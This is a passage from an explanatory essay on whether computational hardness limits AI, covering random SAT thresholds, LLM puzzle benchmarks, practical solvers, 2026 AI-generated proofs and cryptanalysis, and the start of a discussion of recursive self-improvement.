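None of these theorems concerns running time. The usual explanation for the difficulty is how the solutions are arranged. At low ratios, a solver can get from almost any solution to almost any other by changing a few variables at a time. At higher ratios, the solutions split into distant clusters, and moving between clusters means changing a sizeable share of the variables at once. Many variables also freeze, meaning they keep one value throughout a cluster, though that value may differ between clusters. Setting such a variable wrongly rules out every solution in the cluster, and the conflict may not appear until the solver has set many more variables.

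*Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) describes how this affects algorithms with proven guarantees. For large k, a search algorithm by Amin Coja-Oghlan finds solutions up to a clause-to-variable ratio of about 2^k × (ln k)/k, which is also where the clusters appear. The satisfiability threshold is near 2^k × ln 2. For k = 20, ignoring smaller terms, the algorithm finds solutions only up to about a fifth of the threshold.

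The overlap gap property makes the clustering of solutions precise enough to prove that certain algorithms fail. The overlap of two assignments is the percentage of variables on which they agree. Suppose no two solutions have an overlap between, say, 65 and 75 percent, even when they solve different formulas that share only some clauses. Now suppose we replace the clauses of a random formula one at a time until none of the originals remain, running the algorithm after each replacement. The overlap between the algorithm's first answer and its current one starts at 100 percent and ends at about 50 percent, as expected for unrelated assignments. If the algorithm is stable, meaning that its answer changes only slightly when one clause changes, this overlap must pass through the forbidden range, so at least one of the answers is wrong.

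Researchers have refined this argument by comparing many solutions at once. In 2021 Guy Bresler and Brice Huang used this refinement to show that algorithms based on low-degree polynomials fail above about 4.9 × 2^k × (ln k)/k for large k, close to where the known algorithms stop working. In *Sharp Thresholds for the Overlap Gap Property* (2025), Kızıldağ locates the exact point at which the stronger property appears, for formulas whose clauses get longer as the number of variables grows.

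These results rule out broad classes of algorithm but not every efficient one. Random XORSAT, in which each clause specifies whether an odd or even number of its variables must be true, also has distant clusters of solutions and frozen variables. Yet Gaussian elimination, the method that learns parities from clean examples, solves it in polynomial time. The results don't cover Gaussian elimination because it is unstable, meaning that changing one equation can change the whole solution. Nobody has found a comparable method for 3-SAT or proved that none exists.

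### Survey propagation

Clusters turned out to be much less of an obstacle for 3-SAT than this theory suggests. In 2002 Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced survey propagation, an algorithm that uses the clusters. For each variable, it estimates the share of clusters in which the variable is frozen to true, frozen to false, or free.

The estimates come from warnings that clauses send to variables. The clause (x or y or z) warns x to be true when y and z are both forced to be false. If each of those has a probability of one half, the warning has a probability of one quarter. Suppose x appears in three such clauses, and "not x" appears in two others that each warn x to be false with the same probability. Then:

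1. The chance that no clause warns x to be true is (3/4)^3, about 0.42.
2. The chance that no clause warns x to be false is (3/4)^2, about 0.56.
3. Clusters with warnings in both directions cannot exist, so the method discards that case, which leaves a total probability of about 0.75.
4. Within what is left, x is forced to be true 44 percent of the time and false 25 percent of the time, and is otherwise free.

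The algorithm repeats this for every variable until the numbers stop changing. It then fixes the variable most strongly biased toward true or false, simplifies the formula and starts again. When few strongly biased variables remain, an ordinary local search assigns the rest.

Survey propagation solved formulas with a million variables at a ratio of about 4.2, 98 percent of the predicted threshold, and its running time grew only slightly faster than formula size. It is not guaranteed to succeed, it cannot show that a formula is unsatisfiable, and for large k it fails well below the threshold. But backtracking solvers already have difficulty with a few hundred variables near the threshold, so anyone extrapolating from them would have badly underestimated what an algorithm could do with satisfiable formulas.

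### Language models on small formulas

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on about 5,000 random 3-SAT formulas. Some prompts listed the clauses directly, and others disguised them as the task of choosing a menu to suit a group of people with likes and dislikes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 found a correct answer only about 10 percent of the time near the threshold, and did much better on either side of it. DeepSeek R1, the only one tested as a reasoning model, did better near the threshold than the other four did on easy formulas.

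The formulas had at most 10 variables, which allow at most 1,024 assignments. A simple program can try them all almost instantly, so exponential growth cannot explain the failures. A better explanation is that shortcuts work on the easy formulas, as a calculation for 10 variables suggests.

| Ratio | Clauses | Average number of solutions | A shortcut that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 71 | Guess an assignment and repair it |
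| 4.3 | 43 | 3.3 | None |
| 8 | 80 | 0.02 | Answer "unsatisfiable" |

At a ratio of 2, a random assignment satisfies the formula 7 percent of the time, and at 4.3 only 0.3 percent. At 8, "unsatisfiable" is right for at least 97 percent of formulas, and a model could pick that answer merely because the prompt is long. Hazra and colleagues also suspect that models take such shortcuts. They found that most models did better on formulas with more solutions, while R1's accuracy hardly depended on how many there were.

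R1's written reasoning resembled a conventional solver's. It chose variables that appeared often, worked out the consequences and backtracked after contradictions. Its mistakes were mostly oversights, such as checking 47 of 48 clauses or stopping before it had tried every branch. It did worse on problems written as menus than on those written as plain clauses. On 2-SAT, which is solvable in polynomial time, its accuracy was nearly perfect even at the threshold.

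Tests of this kind can overstate a model's ability if they require only a yes-or-no answer. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct called 88.3 percent of unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable, so it would score high on a test set of mostly satisfiable formulas. The study therefore also requires a satisfying assignment, which a program can check.

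A dip in accuracy near the threshold doesn't by itself show that a model cannot reason, because real search takes more work there. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) even started from the premise that a model which truly solves SAT should show the same transition as classical solvers. The bad sign in the 2025 results is the low accuracy on tiny formulas.

### Apple's puzzles and the dispute over output limits

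In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. The models had to write out every move without running code. The main ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, could use up to 64,000 tokens to do so. The researchers sampled 25 answers per model at each puzzle size.

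Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but past some size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help. In River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross in a small boat, Claude failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning.

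Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus. At about 10 tokens per move, a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi solution needs 82,000 tokens, more than the models were allowed. Some models also wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. River Crossing with six or more pairs and a three-person boat has no solution, yet the original test counted every answer to it as a failure.

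Apple's researchers dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but they defended their conclusion. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before the output reached any length limit. They are right about this, and Lawsen accepts that the models collapse well before they reach that limit. A follow-up, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), partly supported each side. Models still stumbled at around eight disks when they solved the puzzle in stages, but they solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when tested only on solvable versions.

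Accumulated small errors can produce much of the collapse. With random sampling, R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2 percent of the time, which is what we would expect if each move had a 0.67 percent chance of being wrong. The same error rate gives the following results for other numbers of disks.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
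| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi plunges between seven and ten disks because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, not because anything special happens to the model. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking for the first c moves of a 10-disk puzzle with shuffled labels. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, and the curve fitted a model of accumulating random errors. The explanation is incomplete, because a constant error rate does not account for the shorter reasoning or for Claude sometimes failing at an earlier move with 12 disks than with 10.

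If small errors are the problem, dividing the work should help. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and co-authors had a small language model solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without error. They gave it the strategy, asked for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers. *LEAD* (2026) also tests a version in which the model sees only the current position and returns one move.

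### Newer models, and models with code

Results from 2026 are mixed. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds at Blocks World, another of Apple's four puzzles, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks. Its reasoning got longer in proportion to the complexity of the plan, whereas the 2025 models had cut theirs short. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models up to GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles and argues that they start to fail as puzzles get more complex. The best models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than these, so the puzzle sizes at which the tested models fail are already out of date.

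Writing code removes the difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen asked four models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. A loop over 1,024 assignments would be enough to solve the formulas of Hazra and colleagues.

Apple's researchers object that code hides what they want to measure, as a calculator would in an exam on integration by hand. That is a fair reason to exclude code from a study of unaided reasoning, but a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do has to include it, because the systems people use can run programs. Even with code, a model can do no better than the solver it runs or invents when it faces a random formula with thousands of variables very close to the threshold.

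### Does the transition carry over to other tasks?

In 1991, Peter Cheeseman, Bob Kanefsky and William Taylor found peaks of difficulty like SAT's in other problems, including graph coloring. Someone arguing for a wall could suggest from this that any reasoning task becomes unmanageable once its constraints are tight enough.

There is some truth in this for large, tightly constrained puzzles, but people and conventional software face the same limit, so it cannot keep AI below human level. A person with pencil and paper would do far worse than a SAT solver on a 500-variable formula at a ratio of 4.27. Beyond the threshold, there is usually no solution, so failing to find one is usually not due to a lack of ability.

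Most tasks also differ from random formulas, which have no structure beyond their ratio of clauses to variables and require the solver to satisfy every clause. When an organizer cannot find a conference timetable that suits all the speakers, she asks one of them to move. Engineers add a margin to a design, and programmers divide a large program into parts that they can test separately. These steps move the problem away from the region where every decision depends on all the others.

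Mathematical research is a more relevant test of long reasoning than a random formula, and an AI system proved the satisfiability conjecture. Gamarnik notes that OpenAI's proof was one of about 370 results on open problems that the company released together. He found it short and technically readable, though repetitive and poor at bringing out its key ideas. Panchenko describes asking ChatGPT whether existing results were enough to locate the threshold. It found the relevant papers and gave an argument that adapted one of their methods to every clause length. Models with a fixed limit of a few dozen dependent steps could not have done this work.

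Training can also move the point at which models fail, as it did for the logic puzzles of Wang and colleagues.

### Sudden jumps during training

Researchers also use "phase transition" for abrupt gains in ability during training or as models get larger, such as the sudden drop in error when networks learned small parities. These gains are unrelated to the threshold in random SAT, which describes how random formulas change as clauses are added.

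Some jumps come from how researchers score the task, as Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors argued in 2023. Suppose training gradually lowers a model's error rate on the Tower of Hanoi from 2 percent per move to 0.2 percent. Its chance of solving the eight-disk puzzle then rises from 0.6 percent to 60 percent. A test that counts only complete solutions would show almost no progress for much of the training and then a rapid rise, because of the same arithmetic that produced the collapse in Apple's tests.

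## Why are problems that are hard in the worst case often solved in practice?

Ordinary SAT solvers fail on random formulas near the satisfiability threshold once these have a few hundred variables. Yet chip designers give the same solvers formulas with a million variables or more and often get an answer within hours. NP-completeness is consistent with both results because it means only that some inputs are hard. Practical problems are often easier because their inputs have structure, small changes to the input can remove the difficulty, a near-optimal answer is good enough, or the inputs are limited in size. These advantages are not guaranteed, and cryptographers design problems so that none of them helps.

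### Structure in real inputs

Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that modern tools can often solve practical instances of SAT and the traveling salesman problem or come close to the best answer, so NP-completeness is now a starting point for trying other approaches. A well-known cartoon in a 1979 textbook on NP-completeness implied that people should give up instead. In it, an employee tells his boss that he can't find a fast algorithm, but neither can a long line of famous people.

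Most SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which dates from the 1990s. The solver sets one variable at a time and works out what each choice forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a new clause that records the cause. Suppose a formula with 100 variables contains

(not a or not b or c) and (not b or not c).

The solver makes a true, then sets 30 unrelated variables, then makes b true. The first clause now forces c to be true and the second forces it to be false. Only a and b caused the conflict, so the solver adds the clause (not a or not b), which rules out a quarter of all assignments. Simple backtracking could run into the same contradiction for each setting of the 30 unrelated variables, up to about a billion times.

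Solvers work well when a few variables determine the rest. In a formula that describes a chip, for example, the input signals determine the output of every gate. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman defined a backdoor as a set of variables that leaves an easy problem once the solver has set them. One logistics planning formula had 6,783 variables but a backdoor of 12, which has only 4,096 possible settings. Finding a small backdoor can be hard, but solvers often come across one by favoring variables that cause many conflicts. In random formulas near the threshold, the known backdoors contain a large share of the variables.

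Fixed-parameter tractability makes a similar idea precise. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 measurements, some pairs of which contradict each other, and wants to remove all the contradictions by deleting at most 20 measurements. This is the Vertex Cover problem, which is NP-complete. There are about 4 × 10^61 sets of 20 measurements to try. But at least one member of every contradictory pair must be deleted, so an algorithm can pick a pair, try deleting each member, and repeat for the contradictions that remain. With a limit of 20 deletions, this produces at most 2^20 cases, or about a million. The running time grows exponentially only with the number of deletions allowed.

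Structure does not always help. SAT solvers are still slow on formulas that encode the multiplication of large numbers, and theorists have no measure of structure that reliably predicts how long a solver will take.

### Fragile hard cases

A linear program maximizes a weighted sum, such as profit, subject to limits on other weighted sums, such as machine hours. The permitted choices form a solid with flat faces, and the best one lies at a corner. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, moves from corner to neighboring corner, improving the value as it goes. It usually needs only a few steps per constraint. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built distorted cubes on which a standard version of the method visits every corner, and with 50 variables there are about 10^15 of them.

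The simplex method takes exponential time on some linear programs, but by 1979 companies had used it for decades without running into one. That year, Leonid Khachiyan proved with a different algorithm that linear programming is in P, so the exponential worst case is a limit of the simplex method rather than of the problem.

In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why the simplex method for linear programming is usually fast in practice despite being slow in the worst case. In their smoothed analysis, an adversary picks the worst input, random noise slightly changes every number in it, and they measure difficulty by the average running time over the noise. They proved that for one version of the simplex method, this average grows only polynomially with the size of the linear program and with 1/σ, where σ is the size of the noise. In 2025, Eleon Bach and Sophie Huiberts proved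 a better bound, which grows only tenfold when the noise is 100 times smaller.

The version they studied follows the outline of the solid's shadow on a plane, so it takes at most one step per corner of the shadow. The outline turns through 360 degrees in total, so if every corner turned by at least a tenth of a degree, there could be at most 3,600 corners. The shadows of Klee and Minty's cubes can have far more because most of their corners turn by a tiny angle, which requires very precise coefficients. Noise makes such small turns rare, and real data on prices or machine hours already contain noise.

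Adding random noise to the input does not make every hard problem easy. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking proved in 2004 that, for a large class of optimization problems, random changes to the costs make a problem easy only if it was already easy when all the numbers are small. The traveling salesman problem is NP-hard even when every distance is 1 or 2, so randomly changing the distances does not make its worst cases easy.

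### Near-optimal answers

If the laboratory doesn't need the smallest possible set of deletions, it can repeatedly pick any contradictory pair and delete both measurements until no contradictions remain. If it picks 500 pairs, it deletes 1,000 measurements. Any solution must delete at least one measurement from each of those pairs, so the minimum is at least 500. This simple method therefore never deletes more than twice as many measurements as necessary.

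Max-Cut, the problem of dividing people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible end up on opposite teams, has a similar guarantee. Tossing a coin for each person separates half the rival pairs on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method that separates at least 87.8 percent as many pairs as the best division. It gives each person a direction in a space of many dimensions, with rivals pointing as far apart as possible, and then forms the teams by cutting the space in half at random.

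Nobody improved on either guarantee for 30 years, and the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, would explain why. A unique game consists of variables and rules that link them in pairs, such as "y is three hours later than x" on a clock with seven hours. Each value of x allows exactly one value of y. If all the rules can hold at once, finding a solution is easy, because we can try each value of one variable and follow the rules from there. Khot conjectured that, if the clock has enough hours, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which 99 percent of the rules can hold at once from games in which no more than 1 percent can.

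OpenAI proved the conjecture in the autumn of 2026. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection*, the proof translates 3-SAT formulas into unique games, and separate proofs establish the limits for Max-Cut and Vertex Cover directly. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, the technique behind the Goemans–Williamson method.

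| Problem | What an efficient algorithm can guarantee | What is NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest route through points on a map | Within 1 percent of the shortest, or any other fixed percentage | The exact shortest |
| Max-Cut | 87.8 percent of the best | Any higher fixed percentage |
| Vertex Cover | Twice the minimum | Any fixed factor below 2 |
| Satisfying as many 3-SAT clauses as possible | 7/8 of the best | Any higher fixed fraction |
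| Clique, with n people | Very little | A group of n^0.01 when one of n^0.99 exists |

No efficient algorithm can do better than the limits in the last column unless P = NP, and for Max-Cut and Vertex Cover this no longer depends on a second conjecture. But these limits apply only to the worst case. Methods for Max-Cut usually do much better than 87.8 percent on ordinary inputs, and a solver can often prove that its answer to a particular input is good. In 2006 David Applegate and co-authors proved that a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip was the shortest possible. The best known algorithm with a worst-case guarantee would take roughly 2^85,900 steps on a problem of that size. They instead used linear programming to show that no route could be shorter, which took about 136 years of processor time spread over many machines.

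### Finite inputs and the refutation of ETH

The 3-SAT algorithm with which OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026 takes, as Computational Complexity reports, about

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps for some constant C, times a polynomial. The factor that multiplies n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the running time eventually drops below the 2^(cn) steps that ETH required, however small the constant c. Anthropic published its own refutation, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler one a month later.

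The factor shrinks extremely slowly. With C = 1 and logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 at n = 65,536, where the algorithm is no faster than trying every assignment. It falls to one half only at n = 2^256, or about 10^77.

The real algorithm stops being an exhaustive search only on much larger inputs than this. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the paper's own parameters to calculate this threshold. The version that achieves the stated running time tries every assignment on all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81. The simpler version in the main text needs more than 2^(10^10) variables before it stops trying every assignment.

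Older algorithms are far better at any input size a computer can store. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes one from 1985 by Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer. The worst-case times, without polynomial factors, are as follows.

| Method | Steps for n variables | Steps for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2^n | 10^30 |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer (1985) | 1.618^n | 8 × 10^20 |
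| Best older randomized methods | about 1.31^n | 5 × 10^11 |
| OpenAI's algorithm (2026) | 2^n at this size | 10^30 |

ETH was widely trusted, but it was false. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists it among three favorite hardness assumptions of its author, Bill Gasarch, that were disproved within about a month. The others were the 3SUM conjecture and the belief that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network takes about n^3 steps, for which Anthropic found a method that takes n^2.9995. Fortnow had written in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be fully confident in the strong form of ETH or in the Unique Games Conjecture. The strong form of ETH turned out to be false, while the Unique Games Conjecture turned out to be true. An argument that AI is impossible because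 of some conjectured lower bound is therefore less secure than long agreement among experts would suggest.

But the refutation changed nothing at usable sizes. Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat CDCL in practice. For a network of a million points, the new shortest-route method saves less than 1 percent before overheads. If ETH had been true, it would not have settled much at usable sizes either, because it would have been compatible with an algorithm that takes 2^(n/1000) steps, which could handle 30,000 variables in about a second. A forecast about real systems needs actual constants and input sizes, which ETH did not supply.

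### Which assumptions still stand?

| Assumption | Standing on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Open |
| ETH and its stronger form, SETH | False |
| 3SUM needs about n^2 steps, all-pairs shortest routes about n^3 | False by tiny margins |
| 3-SAT needs 2^(n^c) steps for some c > 0 | Open |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Proved |
| VP ≠ VNP | Proved |
| Factoring large numbers is hard for ordinary computers | Open, though a large quantum computer could do it |
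| General lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers | Open |
| Structured lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | Weakened by Anthropic's quasipolynomial algorithm |

Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with the fourth row. He also proposes weaker conjectures for the other two problems, such as a lower bound of n^1.5 for 3SUM, though AI may refute those as well.

Many bounds derived from ETH could still be true. The new algorithm also does not speed up solving the traveling salesman problem. Writing a 100-city problem as a SAT formula takes about 10,000 variables, one for each combination of a city and a place in the route. Even a much faster SAT algorithm would take longer on 10,000 variables than the best direct method, which needs about 2^100 steps.

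The proof of VP ≠ VNP adds a lower bound that depends on no assumption, but it too describes what happens as n, the number of rows in a matrix, grows. For a matrix with a million rows, Anthropic's lower bound on computing the permanent is about n^2.7 if we ignore the constant in the exponent, while the best known methods take about 2^n steps. When no entry is negative, an efficient randomized algorithm from 2001 computes the permanent to within 1 percent, so accepting an approximate answer helps here as well.

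In Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives an example of why the VP ≠ VNP proof does not carry over to P versus NP. Deciding whether a simple circuit of "and" and "or" gates ever outputs "true" is NP-complete. The corresponding question for arithmetic circuits, whether a polynomial is ever nonzero, is easy because evaluating it at a few random points almost always gives the answer. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 percent. It dropped from 97 to 95 percent when ETH was refuted, and the VP ≠ VNP proof raised it by one point.

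### Proof search as a test case

Mathematics is a good test of whether hardness theorems can predict what AI will do, because theorists made the prediction decades ago and we can now compare it with the results. Dean and Naibo trace the argument to the early 1970s. In 1973 James Lighthill blamed AI's disappointing progress on a "combinatorial explosion" of possibilities. A year later Michael Rabin gave this argument a mathematical basis in a paper on theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence.

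Rabin's main example was Presburger arithmetic, which consists of statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication. One such statement is that every number equals y + y or y + y + 1 for some y. An algorithm can decide whether any such statement is true. But Rabin and Michael Fischer proved that for some constant c > 0, every such algorithm needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n, once n is large enough. If c were 0.1, some statements of 100 symbols could need more than 10^308 steps. Rabin concluded that even for rather short statements, finding a proof would very often be impossible in practice.

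Dean and Naibo argued in 2024 that open questions would stay hard for computers because no algorithm can decide which statements are provable. This was an updated version of Rabin's argument. Its weak point, which they recognized, is the step from arbitrary statements to the questions that mathematicians ask. They compared this step to testing whether a number is prime, where there has long been a fast special method for numbers of the form 2^m − 1. They accepted that their argument would seem less relevant if automated methods settled a famous open question, but they knew of no such case.

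The successes Dean and Naibo knew of looked like brute force. In 2016, for instance, Marijn Heule and co-authors showed that if we color every whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, some three numbers of the same color satisfy a² + b² = c². A SAT solver checked the cases in about two days on 800 processors and produced a proof of nearly 200 terabytes. Dean and Naibo argued that such methods could settle only statements of a logically simple form, which a finite search can confirm.

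### The results of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in a day than in the previous three decades.

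| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems fully solved | 63 percent of the 372 |
| Problems solved in special cases | 27 percent |
| Results that are counterexamples | 21 percent |
| Results with a complete computer-checked proof | 42 percent |
| Proofs withdrawn within four days | 3 |
| Typical computation per result | about 3 hours, or very roughly $100 to $1,000 |

Brute force cannot explain these results. Leech and colleagues estimate that each took between 1 and 20 million tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token texts, so the model must have been very selective about what it tried. Only about a fifth of the results are counterexamples, the kind of answer a search could most easily find by chance.

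The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November, says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. A search through the zeros could have disproved it by finding one off the line, but no finite search of that kind could have confirmed it. It is therefore not one of the simple statements to which Dean and Naibo expected AI to be confined. OpenAI's AI has also settled a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which Dean and Naibo also gave as an example of a substantial open question. The Riemann proof fills 17 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that several AI results had needed to be retracted, none of which had a Lean certificate.

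Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that if P equaled NP, a computer could efficiently find any formal proof that is not too long. AI has found proofs without such an algorithm. Mathematicians tend to ask questions that connect to existing theories, so a model that has learned those theories has far fewer options to consider than it would in the worst case.

### Did AI solve only the problems with findable proofs?

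A defender of the hardness argument can reply that the model solved under 10 percent of the problems it received. Perhaps the solved ones happened to have proofs within reach of known techniques, and most of the others do not. This would be consistent with the theorems, which allow some instances to be easy.

The reply is partly right. Any problem that someone has solved had a findable proof, and some of the other 3,600 problems may have no proof that anyone could ever find. But the reply does little to defend a limit on AI unless it can identify the unfindable proofs in advance. OpenAI gave the model problems that human experts had failed to solve, without knowing which ones it would solve. The hardness argument did not predict that hundreds would be solved in one release.

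The limits of what models could prove also shifted within weeks. In October, OpenAI's model could prove only a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip where they might lie. The full proof came six weeks later. The October release also contained a lower bound of order n^3 on the size of the determinant needed to express the permanent, and by late November Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved bounds that exceed every polynomial. The October attempts used only a few hours of computation per problem, so many of the failures may reflect that small effort or the limits of one model.

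AI could still reach a limit later. Fortnow believes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch imagines that within ten years AI will have proved everything that known techniques can prove. He doubts that a problem still unsolved by then would necessarily need new ideas, since AI may never make every connection between the parts of mathematics. A shortage of new ideas would be a different limit from the one Rabin described, and people would face it too.

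### Problems that are hard on purpose

Fortnow wrote in November 2026 that we are running out of practical problems that would still need P = NP, and he named codebreaking as the exception. A good cipher is designed to lack the features that make other hard problems manageable. Software picks the key at random, so typical keys are as hard to find as any, and randomly altering a key doesn't make it easier to find. A nearly correct key is useless, because one wrong bit out of 128 turns the message into gibberish. Designers also try to leave no structure that an attacker could use, and they make the key long enough that finding it is infeasible. A machine that tried 10^18 keys a second would need about 10 trillion years to try all 2^128.

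Cryptographers have no proof that their problems are hard (benwr, 2026, *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*). The main evidence is that years have passed without a successful attack, and AI has begun to find attacks that people had missed.

HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST was evaluating, had survived two years of expert review. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an Anthropic model, working largely on its own, found a hidden symmetry in the scheme in about 60 hours. This cut the work of recovering a key in the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, few enough for a single server. The designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme. Unlike the refutation of ETH, this attack greatly reduced the work at a problem size that computers can handle.

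Anthropic's quantum attack on structured lattices is more like the ETH result. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Three companion papers support the security of lattice-based encryption. Designers use structured lattices because their regularity makes keys much smaller, but attackers can also try to exploit that regularity. A public key takes 1,184 bytes in one common version of the ML-KEM standard and 15,632 bytes in a comparable scheme without the structure.

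The public record may not show how well supported these assumptions are. In early December the US National Security Agency urged an immediate move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Zvi (2026) writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warning. In a joint statement quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, government agencies said that recent AI advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat to cryptography". Until the companies publish the findings, outsiders cannot tell which assumptions the findings weaken, or by how much.

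## Can complexity theory rule out runaway self-improvement?

Complexity theory cannot rule out runaway self-improvement, because it does not determine whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. Only measurements can settle that, and those available so far are compatible with progress either speeding up or slowing down. Growth must eventually stop, but it could stop far above human level.

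### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine much better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing the term "recursive self-improvement" for this process in the 2000s. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement.

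Two papers from Forethought revived the argument in 2025. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. They focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost at once, while new chips take years to design and manufacture. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that growth in AI research effort could fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, but AI cognitive labor is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labor, so the total would grow much faster once the two are of similar size.

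### Each improvement is harder than the last

Critics reply that improvements get harder to find. The computer scientist Toby Walsh gave computational complexity as one reason for doubt in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). If a problem takes 2^n steps for an input of size n, each doubling of a machine's speed lets it handle only one more unit of input in the same time, so exponential growth in speed brings only linear progress. Sebastian Benthall argued in 2017 that a system cannot improve its predictions very far by rewriting itself, because accuracy also depends on data and hardware.

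*The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026) makes the economic version of the case. Research by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Mukunda sees the same pattern in theoretical physics, where breakthroughs came easily in the years after quantum mechanics and have been much rarer since.

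The critics are right that each improvement is harder than the last, but if AI does the research, research capacity grows too. Suppose that capacity doubles each time the software becomes twice as good. If each doubling of software quality takes three times as much work as the last, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, it takes three quarters as long, and progress speeds up even though the improvements keep getting harder.

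Bloom's figures for chips fall well on the second side of this line. Density doubled about every two years, or about 20 times in four decades. The number of researchers grew 18-fold over the same period, so each doubling took only about 16 percent more researchers than the previous one. Progress in chips stayed steady instead of accelerating because denser chips did not produce proportionally more chip researchers.

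### A growth model

Economists have a standard equation for this, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In the notation of this discussion,

(dA/dt)/A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β).

A is the level of the software, measured here by how much research AI can do on a fixed number of chips. R is the research input, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The left side is the growth rate of A.

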